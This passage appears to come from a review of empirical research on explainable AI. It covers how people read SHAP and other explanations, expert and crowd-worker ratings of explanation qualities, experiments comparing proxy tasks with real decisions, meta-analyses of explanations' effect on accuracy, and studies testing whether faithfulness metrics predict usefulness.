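Defenders of these methods could reply that SHAP worked correctly in all of these studies. Participants didn't know what the scores meant, and some of the plots were badly designed. One participant in the 2020 study noticed that the scales differed from plot to plot, but many others missed it. If those are the problems, the remedy is to teach people better and draw better plots.

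The way an explanation is displayed affects how people judge a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five visualisation tools, including LIME and SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. The better people understood the explanations, the less they trusted the models. When the researchers redesigned the plots to be easier to understand, participants noticed more bias and trusted the models less, which was appropriate because the models were biased.

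However, a clear explanation can encourage people to read too much into it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were likely to misinterpret true, easy-to-follow explanations by drawing conclusions about things the explanations left out. Participants made more of these mistakes when the model itself seemed easy to understand. The participant who thought that the spike at 38 "makes sense" had read the plot correctly and was wrong only to assume that there was a good reason for the spike.

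The evidence on training and experience is mixed. Participants in the 2020 survey with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were slightly more sceptical of the model. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but few could explain the scores. In the 2024 experiment, experienced people were a little less likely to accept the wrong answers that the plots suggested, but experience didn't predict whether they would settle for a merely plausible answer. The interactive dashboards didn't improve accuracy, and participants found them tiring.

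In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on data about *Titanic* passengers. The novices treated SHAP as the truth and built their account of the data around it. The experts started with their own hypotheses, skimmed the plots and often preferred to write their own code. This kept them from trusting SHAP too much, but several wrongly blamed it for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two experts recognised that the plots had helped reveal these problems.

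The novices answered 81% of the questions at the end correctly and the experts 74%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions were largely about reading explanations, which suited the novices because they had studied the plots closely. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts' experience was limited. The study also shows how hard it has become to recruit suitable people online. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of recruits after finding that most of those they interviewed knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study.

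One expert wondered whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. The proofs about feature scores show that it isn't, and a short lesson could have explained this. Such training would help most when methods disagree, because people who know what each method calculates can pick the one that answers their question. It would help less with the spike at 38, because even someone who understands SHAP perfectly can't tell from the scores whether 38-year-olds really earned more or somebody filled in missing ages as 38.

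## Ratings of which qualities matter for which task

When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists to choose between conflicting explanations, they gave them no purpose to choose by. In their 2022 survey, Liao and colleagues started from the purpose. They described what someone wanted an explanation for and asked people how important various qualities would be. The six uses were:

- model improvement, such as debugging;
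- capability assessment, or finding out what a system can and can't do before relying on it;
- decision support, or making a decision with the help of the system's recommendation;
- adapting control, or adjusting how the system works with one's own data and preferences;
- domain learning, or using the model to learn about its subject;
- model auditing, such as checking that a system complies with the law.

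Thirty-five experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, rated twelve criteria for these uses on a scale from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Many of the criteria came from the fact sheets by Sokol and Flach. The table lists them in order of their overall rating by the experts, with the average ratings for three of the uses:

| Criterion | What the explanation does | Model improvement | Decision support | Auditing |
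|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Reflects how the AI really reaches its recommendations | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Translucence | Is open about its own limits, such as when it holds | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Uncertainty | Shows how sure the AI is | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Stability | Stays consistent for similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Interactivity | Can answer follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
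| Comprehensibility | Is easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Coverage | Includes everything behind a recommendation, or applies to many recommendations | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Actionability | Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Compactness | Gives only necessary information | 3.42 | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| Coherence | Fits what the user already knows about the subject | 3.18 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
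| Personalization | Suits the user's needs and preferences, such as level of detail | 2.67 | 3.43 | 2.57 |
| Novelty | Tells the user something new or surprising | 2.88 | 3.20 | 2.37 |

Ratings of coverage varied the most across tasks, from 4.37 for auditing to 3.11 for decision support, where it came last. Interactivity came first for decision support and ninth for model improvement. One expert said that coverage matters for understanding a whole system, whereas someone using a single recommendation needs to know how certain it is. Another assumed that people who improve models have the skills to investigate without asking the system follow-up questions.

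The experts' relative ratings of the criteria varied with the explanation's use (p = 0.038), but that p-value alone is not strong evidence. Only the p-value is worth reporting, because the F value printed for this result is probably a misprint. It repeats the F value for a different effect and doesn't fit the p-value.

Liao and colleagues detected no difference in the ratings between application domains. Each expert considered one of five systems, for investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. With only about seven experts per system, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

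Researchers who agree that priorities depend on the use can still disagree about what those priorities should be. *Position* recommends prioritising robustness (another word for stability) for regulatory auditing and fast computation for interactive debugging. The experts in the survey rated stability higher for model improvement than for auditing. The survey's twelve criteria did not include speed.

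### Experts and possible users

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 crowd workers with investment experience. The workers first learned the criteria through examples from a film recommender, then answered questions about an AI investment adviser. They rated five uses but not model improvement, because most had never developed a model.

The crowd workers agreed with the experts that coverage matters more for auditing (4.19) than for decision support (3.59), but their gap was half as large as the experts'. They ranked interactivity only seventh for decision support. For capability assessment, they rated personalization 4.28, tied for first place, while the experts ranked it ninth.

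Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagine users asking questions until they find what they need, while users might prefer a system that gives them the right explanation without being asked. They also warn that the two groups may have understood the terms differently. Either way, a designer who relied only on the experts could build a question-and-answer system for users who wanted something else.

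People with the same task can also disagree, which an average rating for each use doesn't show. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated how understandable and actionable they found explanations of a model that predicted whether patients needed to be hospitalised. No two clinicians reached even moderate agreement on any of the three explanation methods. Ratings of one method, a Bayesian network, also differed by medical specialty and years of experience.

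### Turning ratings into weights

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings to choose between explanation methods. A developer would score each method on every criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's importance for the intended use, and add up the results.

Suppose explainer P produces thorough reports but can hardly answer questions, while Q answers questions well but covers little of the model. Three criteria are enough to show the calculation, with the experts' ratings as weights:

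| | Coverage | Interactivity | Faithfulness | Total for decision support | Total for auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for decision support | 3.11 | 4.29 | 4.14 | | |
| Weight for auditing | 4.37 | 3.89 | 4.54 | | |
| Explainer P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.97 | 8.34 |
| Explainer Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.68 | 8.06 |

For example, P's total for decision support is 0.9 × 3.11 + 0.2 × 4.29 + 0.8 × 4.14 = 6.97. Q scores higher for decision support and P scores higher for auditing, although neither explainer has changed.

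P and Q are equally faithful, and P's lead in coverage is as large as Q's lead in interactivity, so the winner depends only on which of those two criteria weighs more. For decision support, the experts clearly rated interactivity above coverage (p = 0.004). For auditing, they rated coverage higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The crowd workers' ratings produce the same winners, but by only 0.13 points each time.

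Liao and colleagues also suggest comparing one method's totals across uses to find out where it is unsuitable. Each total should be taken as a share of the maximum for that use, because the auditing weights are higher on the whole. Q's total is higher for auditing (8.06) than for decision support (7.68), but it is a smaller share of the maximum (63% compared with 67%).

A more serious problem is that a high score on one criterion can hide a failure on another. Suppose an explainer R covers everything and answers every question, scoring 1 on both criteria, but scores only 0.1 for faithfulness. It beats P and Q for both uses, with 7.81 for decision support and 8.71 for auditing, even though its low faithfulness makes it a very poor choice for an auditor. The ranking can also depend on how the rating scale is numbered. If "not important" counts as 0 instead of 1, every weight falls by 1, and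 Q narrowly overtakes R for decision support. A safer procedure would be to reject any method below some minimum level of faithfulness and use the weights only to choose among the rest.

The scores also depend on how they are measured. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that any two of the three definitions of faithfulness it considers can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless its definition is given. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found three studies of decision support that assessed both correctness and coverage, and each measured them differently.

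### A recent scheme with fixed weights

Developers have continued to work on weighted scores. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) rates five types of explanation from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combines these into a total for each of three groups of stakeholders. Before any adjustment for the setting, its formulas give these totals:

| Type of explanation | 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability | 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability | 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debugging + 0.1 × efficiency |
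|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| LIME | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Extracted rules | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Typical examples | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

A different type of explanation scores highest in each column. But the property ratings come mainly from a synthesis of the literature, so this result follows from the input numbers and isn't evidence about what helps each group. The middle column gives no weight to fidelity, so a counterfactual method that produced false explanations would keep its perfect 5.0 there, even though the crowd workers in the 2022 survey considered faithfulness the most important criterion.

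Another approach is to combine several explanations into a single compromise. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) tried this on data about student depression. With one of its two ranking procedures, the combined explanation had an average rank of 3.0 out of 4 for stability, where 1 is best, compared with 1.1 for SHAP. Someone who needed a stable explanation would therefore have been better off with SHAP alone. The combined explanation also ranked slightly behind SHAP for faithfulness, but it did better on a third measure.

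### Why faithfulness came first

Both groups in Liao and colleagues' survey gave faithfulness the highest overall rating, 4.30 among experts and 4.38 among crowd workers. The experts' average rating for it was at least 4.09 for every use, and no other criterion ever scored detectably higher. This supports the weak claim, that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient, better than the strong claim, that no criterion holds across contexts. Translucence and uncertainty also scored highly for every use, and their overall ratings were so close to that of faithfulness that the order of the top three is uncertain. Novelty was always at or near the bottom. Much of the ranking was therefore similar across uses, and the differences were mainly in criteria such as coverage, interactivity and personalization.

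However, the ratings don't measure how much faithfulness people would give up for a simpler explanation, because participants could rate all twelve criteria as very important. Real methods often have to sacrifice one criterion for another. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that any method has to balance faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity to suit the task. One expert in the survey was willing to accept less faithfulness in capability assessment because leaving out details might help beginners.

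More ratings wouldn't solve this problem if people still had no task to do. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected about 633,000 ratings of image explanations from 24 annotators, but none of the questions was about whether an explanation helped anyone do anything. The annotators preferred heatmaps to explanations based on named concepts on five of six questions, including whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether it could be trusted. The exception was how much an explanation changed when the researchers had altered the image heavily and the model's prediction was wrong. Heatmaps were rated lower there because they changed little, which is desirable when an image has barely changed.

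### Testing the qualities instead of rating them

All these ratings are opinions, and people's preferences don't reliably predict how well they perform with an explanation. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) note in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* that the 2022 survey measured only perceived helpfulness. They measured performance instead, using feature scores they had optimised for particular qualities. Some scores were as faithful as possible to the model's behaviour near each case. Others were sparse (mostly zero), robust (stable) or both.

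Participants used these scores to answer questions about the health of imaginary aliens, so that real medical knowledge couldn't help them. They did one of three tasks:

- decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis;
- say whether a patient's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed;
- predict whether the diagnosis would be "healthy" or "sick".

After ten practice cases with answers, participants answered 30 test questions. The researchers analysed the 156 of 287 recruits who had passed comprehension checks.

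Faithful scores were clearly best for detecting the forbidden trait (p < 0.01 against each alternative). This matches the views of the experts, who rated faithfulness highest for auditing. Simulated users had done best with robust scores on the question about a changed measurement, but among all the real participants, robust scores had a clear advantage only over sparse ones.

Robust scores were expected to have an advantage because the risk function had a long-term trend with small wiggles on top. Suppose risk generally rises by 1 for each unit of a measurement, but a wiggle gives it a slope of −2 at the patient's current value. A user who sees the locally faithful score of −2 would expect a one-unit increase to lower the risk, while a user who sees the robust score of 1 would correctly expect the risk to rise. The locally faithful score is accurate at the current value, but not over the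 larger change the user is asking about.

Nofshin and colleagues had used the simulated users to predict 17 differences between types of explanation. Results from real participants confirmed 7 of them and reversed none. Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 held. Many of the other participants had apparently been guessing, so excluding them makes it easier to see how the explanations affected people who used them. But selecting participants by their results also makes the count of 13 less reliable, and it leaves only about five people per group. Even the full groups had a median of ten people, so some of the unconfirmed differences may be real. The experiment also didn't vary coverage or interactivity, so it can't show whether the experts were right about the contrasts that decide between P and Q.

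## Experiments comparing artificial test tasks with real decisions

Participants in the alien experiment could hardly answer the questions without using the feature scores. In a real decision, people can ignore an explanation or accept the model's answer without reading further. Many studies nevertheless test explanations on proxy tasks, which are artificial substitutes for real decisions, such as guessing the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations on both kinds of task to see whether the results would match.

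Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered each question, and the researchers had scripted its answers so that 75% were right. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of plates presented as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised.

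In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and guessed what the AI would answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations in both styles.

| Task | Measure | Similar examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's answer | Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
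| | Trusted more by | 58% | 42% |
| | Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the fat content | Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| | Trusted more by | 35% | 65% |
| | Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences reversed between the tasks, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

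When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists, although they trusted the version with examples less. When the AI was right, they did slightly better with ingredient lists, at 81% compared with 78%. The AI was right three times out of four, and weighting these results accordingly gives nearly equal overall accuracy, 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists.

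A designer could therefore have concluded from correct guesses in the proxy task that the two styles are equally good, from preferences in the decision task that ingredient lists are better, or from accuracy on the AI's mistakes that examples are better. People in the proxy task also preferred examples, which happened to be the style that helped people catch errors. The experiment is a stronger warning against relying on preference and trust than against relying on proxy tasks.

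People given either kind of explanation were more accurate than those given only the AI's answers (74% against 68%). The evidence for this difference is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because only 19 people had no explanations and the test treated each of their 456 answers as if it came from a different person.

### Why the task might change the result

Buçinca and colleagues think the cause is attention. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but in the decision task they could judge a plate of food without reading the explanation. Many people avoid effortful thinking when they can. Participants in the proxy task said that ingredient lists took more thought than examples, so people in the decision task may have accepted the AI's answer without checking the lists.

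This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure effort or attention in the decision task. The tasks also differed in other ways. Only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content, and the question about their preference was hypothetical, since they hadn't used the AI to judge any food.

A smaller study gives the idea some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, similar to the proxy task result. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. If so, asking people to think aloud, a standard method for studying how they use explanations, also changes how they use them. But graduate students in a laboratory may simply have different preferences from online workers. The participants in the smaller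 study also accepted the AI's mistakes more often with examples, the opposite of what happened in the larger experiment.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes another, more direct experiment, which made people engage with the AI's advice, for example by having them wait before they saw an explanation. People then accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best with the designs that they liked and trusted the least.

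Because the AI was scripted, the food experiments compare two ways of presenting an explanation, not two explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. They also involved only lay people and covered a single topic. Still, they are a reason to be careful with studies that measure only preferences. For example, Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, had people who work with credit and insurance systems rate different displays. These users preferred concise displays, while developers and compliance officers often preferred more complete ones. The ratings don't show which display would lead to better decisions.

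### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily make better decisions with its help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The predicted prices were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

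The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. For each apartment, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, following the advice would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

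The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though the weights should have made the problem easy to notice. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

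These participants had paid attention to the model, since they had to guess its output every time, but they seem to have missed that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they were shown the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Making people attend to an explanation may therefore not be enough if it draws their attention away from the case they have to decide.

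The evidence on mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments. For the other one, which had two bathrooms, showing people the model's weights made no detectable difference to how far they moved from its prediction, although their price estimates were worse. Participants also received a flat payment, so they had little reason to look for errors.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested a different task, choosing between models. They showed 796 people feature scores from two models that predicted Airbnb rental prices and asked which model was more accurate. People were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% with random scores. Most of SHAP's advantage came from a version of the data with eight additional features (69.5% against 60.2%). The number of features in the explanation made no detectable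 difference, although in the apartment experiments a visible model had been easier to predict when it had fewer features. Dinu and colleagues therefore question whether ease of prediction is a good stand-in for usefulness in other tasks.

### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

In the food experiment, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in a series of earlier studies. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better. Explanations can improve people's accuracy in this way merely by persuading them to agree with an AI that is more accurate than they are.

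Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

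On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answers and confidence reached 89%. On the other two tasks, people with this help also did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations didn't detectably improve accuracy further; with LIME highlights, for example, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

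Poor explanations are unlikely to be the reason accuracy didn't rise. People wrote the explanations for the logic questions, basing them on a preparation book, and these didn't raise accuracy either. For the reviews, replacing LIME's highlights with phrases one of the researchers picked made no significant difference. People did like the human-made explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

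Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people were about 5% more accurate with highlighted words than with the confidence figure alone. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and they found out after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest they may have learned to be wary of the AI.

### The average effect is small

The most recent meta-analysis is by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles and covers only decisions with a right and a wrong answer. It leaves out studies in which people had to guess a model's output. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

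| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.09 is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Almost all of the benefit in the first row therefore comes from the AI's answers. In the studies with a low risk of bias, explanations had an effect of only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

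A small average could hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag found no significant difference between feature scores (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), so the type of explanation doesn't seem to explain the variation. After Haag removed the five most extreme of 68 comparisons, chance could account for most of the remaining differences. Although removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike, explanations probably made little difference in most of these experiments. Effects could still be larger in tasks that researchers have rarely studied.

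### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for such tasks. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI identified the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

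The highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium ones. The largest mazes, 50 squares wide, took a lot of effort to solve but much less to check. On these, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit, and they were more accurate overall.

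Another group got the same route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, and did no better than people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, so the difference came from how hard that information was to use. For a further group, the researchers made errors much easier to spot by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people.

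People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its answer is worth at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents with the large bonus and 0.2 cents with the small one. With the small bonus, accepting the AI's answer to save effort may be quite sensible. In the last study, people put a higher price on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

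*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A highlighted route does this, as does a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question, but a list of important features usually doesn't. In the loan example, an employee can see that income and debt counted against the applicant, but not whether the applicant would have failed to repay. When a decision depends on the future, there may be no way to check the answer in time.

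To support the claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether they thought the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People and the AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where they thought it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the benefit.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. They counted the food experiment as one without verification, although people who saw similar examples caught more of the AI's mistakes. One of their five successes is a quiz experiment, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which the AI did better alone. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed how much effort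 checking took and measured the effect.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to this kind of decision, because people can use the highlighted route to check an exit even if the AI found that exit in some other way. The route explains why the exit is right, not why the AI chose it, which is enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept the answer. An engineer who wants to find out why the AI goes through walls still needs a faithful explanation, and Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about individual cases.

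### Learning from feedback

People may also learn when to trust an AI by finding out whether its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in 74 earlier studies. They compared how well people performed with an AI to how well the person or the AI performed alone, whichever was better, so a positive effect means that the two together beat either one alone.

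When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and model together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate for the same comparison was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. The difference between these two groups was large but uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

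Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. The studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. People who judged beer reviews got feedback after every answer and did better than the AI, but they did just as well without explanations, so a successful partnership doesn't prove that the explanations helped. An experiment that varied both feedback and explanations could separate their effects.

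### Explanations of language models' answers

Recent experiments have replaced scripted advice with language models, which can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that help people predict what a model will do from those that help them judge whether a particular answer is right. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs the second kind, but a proxy task based on prediction doesn't measure how well an explanation helps with that judgment.

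*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations on people who could not check the answers. Some participants saw the reasoning text a model produced before answering, and others saw explanations it wrote afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. Participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was, and could open two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance on the model. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognise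 persuasive but misleading explanations.

These results fit the idea that explanations are less likely to mislead people who can check the answer, but the two experiments differed in more than access to evidence. Checking can also be possible but difficult. A long piece of reasoning, like the written directions for the maze, may contain everything a reader needs to find an error but take too much effort to go through. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether people can find the faulty step in a model's reasoning as well as notice that something is wrong.

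## Experiments testing whether numerical scores predict usefulness

Researchers could avoid many experiments with people if a computed score showed which explanations help. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether the deletion score, the usual measure of faithfulness for heatmaps, can show this. They measured how much six kinds of heatmap helped people learn to predict an image classifier's answers, then checked whether the kinds with better deletion scores had helped more.

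They gathered data from 1,150 online workers, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each worker did one of three tasks and saw one kind of heatmap or none:

- Husky or wolf: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Half of its answers were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- Leaves: the classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves look alike in outline. Few lay people would know the difference.
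- Foxes: a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Again, half of the answers were wrong.

Each participant completed three sessions. A session began with five images, shown with the classifier's answers and, for most participants, heatmaps. Participants then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps mattered because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

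### The utility score

For each session, Colin and colleagues calculated

utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without explanations

where accuracy is the share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly. On the husky task, people trained with Grad-CAM got 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% right in the three sessions, while people trained without heatmaps got 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall score is the area under the curve through these ratios, scaled so that 1 means no benefit, and here it is the same as their average, 1.34.

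| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency (the model's slope for each pixel) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Meaningless heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

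On the husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmap. On the leaf task, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. No method helped on the fox task.

Saliency tied for last on the husky task and for first on the leaves, which suggests that the best method depends on the task. But with about 30 people per method, the leaf scores are too close together for their order to be reliable. The scores are also hard to compare between tasks, because people without heatmaps already did well on the leaves and even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33 there. Grad-CAM achieved about half of the possible gain on the husky task and 30% of it on the leaves.

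The meaningless heatmaps highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier. Colin and colleagues included them to control for the possibility that any heatmap would make people pay more attention. They conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the table supports this only weakly, since these heatmaps scored slightly above 1 on the leaves.

### Deletion scores and two other predictors

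Across the methods, the relationship between deletion scores and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Some of the least useful heatmaps on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. The scores also did not explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes.

Choosing the heatmap with the best deletion score would have been a bad strategy on these tasks. But the experiment can't establish that more faithful heatmaps are less useful, because each task compares only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

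Colin and colleagues tried two other predictors. One was the complexity of a heatmap, estimated from how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the husky task, but the result on the leaves task was inconclusive.

The other predictor, how similar the highlighted parts look in both classes, worked better. Heatmaps show only where to look, so if one highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the classifier relies on their shape, size or colour. This matters most when the ears look alike in both classes. Colin and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity that approximates human judgement, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the similarity was higher. This similarity was high for the fox images with every method.

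This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the three tasks differ in many other ways. If it is right, more faithful heatmaps wouldn't help people on the fox task. They would need an explanation that describes the feature as well as its location.

### Metrics for counterfactuals and people's ratings

Counterfactual explanations have their own automatic metrics, which Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared with people's opinions. They generated counterfactuals for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, and whether a patient had heart disease. For example, a counterfactual might name changes to a mushroom's smell and colour that would make the model classify it as edible. The researchers selected 85 counterfactuals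 and calculated seven metrics for each:

- sparsity, the number of features changed;
- proximity, the total size of the changes;
- closeness, the distance to similar cases in the training data;
- diversity, how unrelated the changed features are to each other;
- oracle score, how strongly two separately trained models agree on the new class;
- trust score, how much nearer the changed case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class;
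- completeness, here meaning how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

The researchers excluded one person who failed the attention checks, leaving 167 people who each rated 12 counterfactuals. They said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers to the five questions were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

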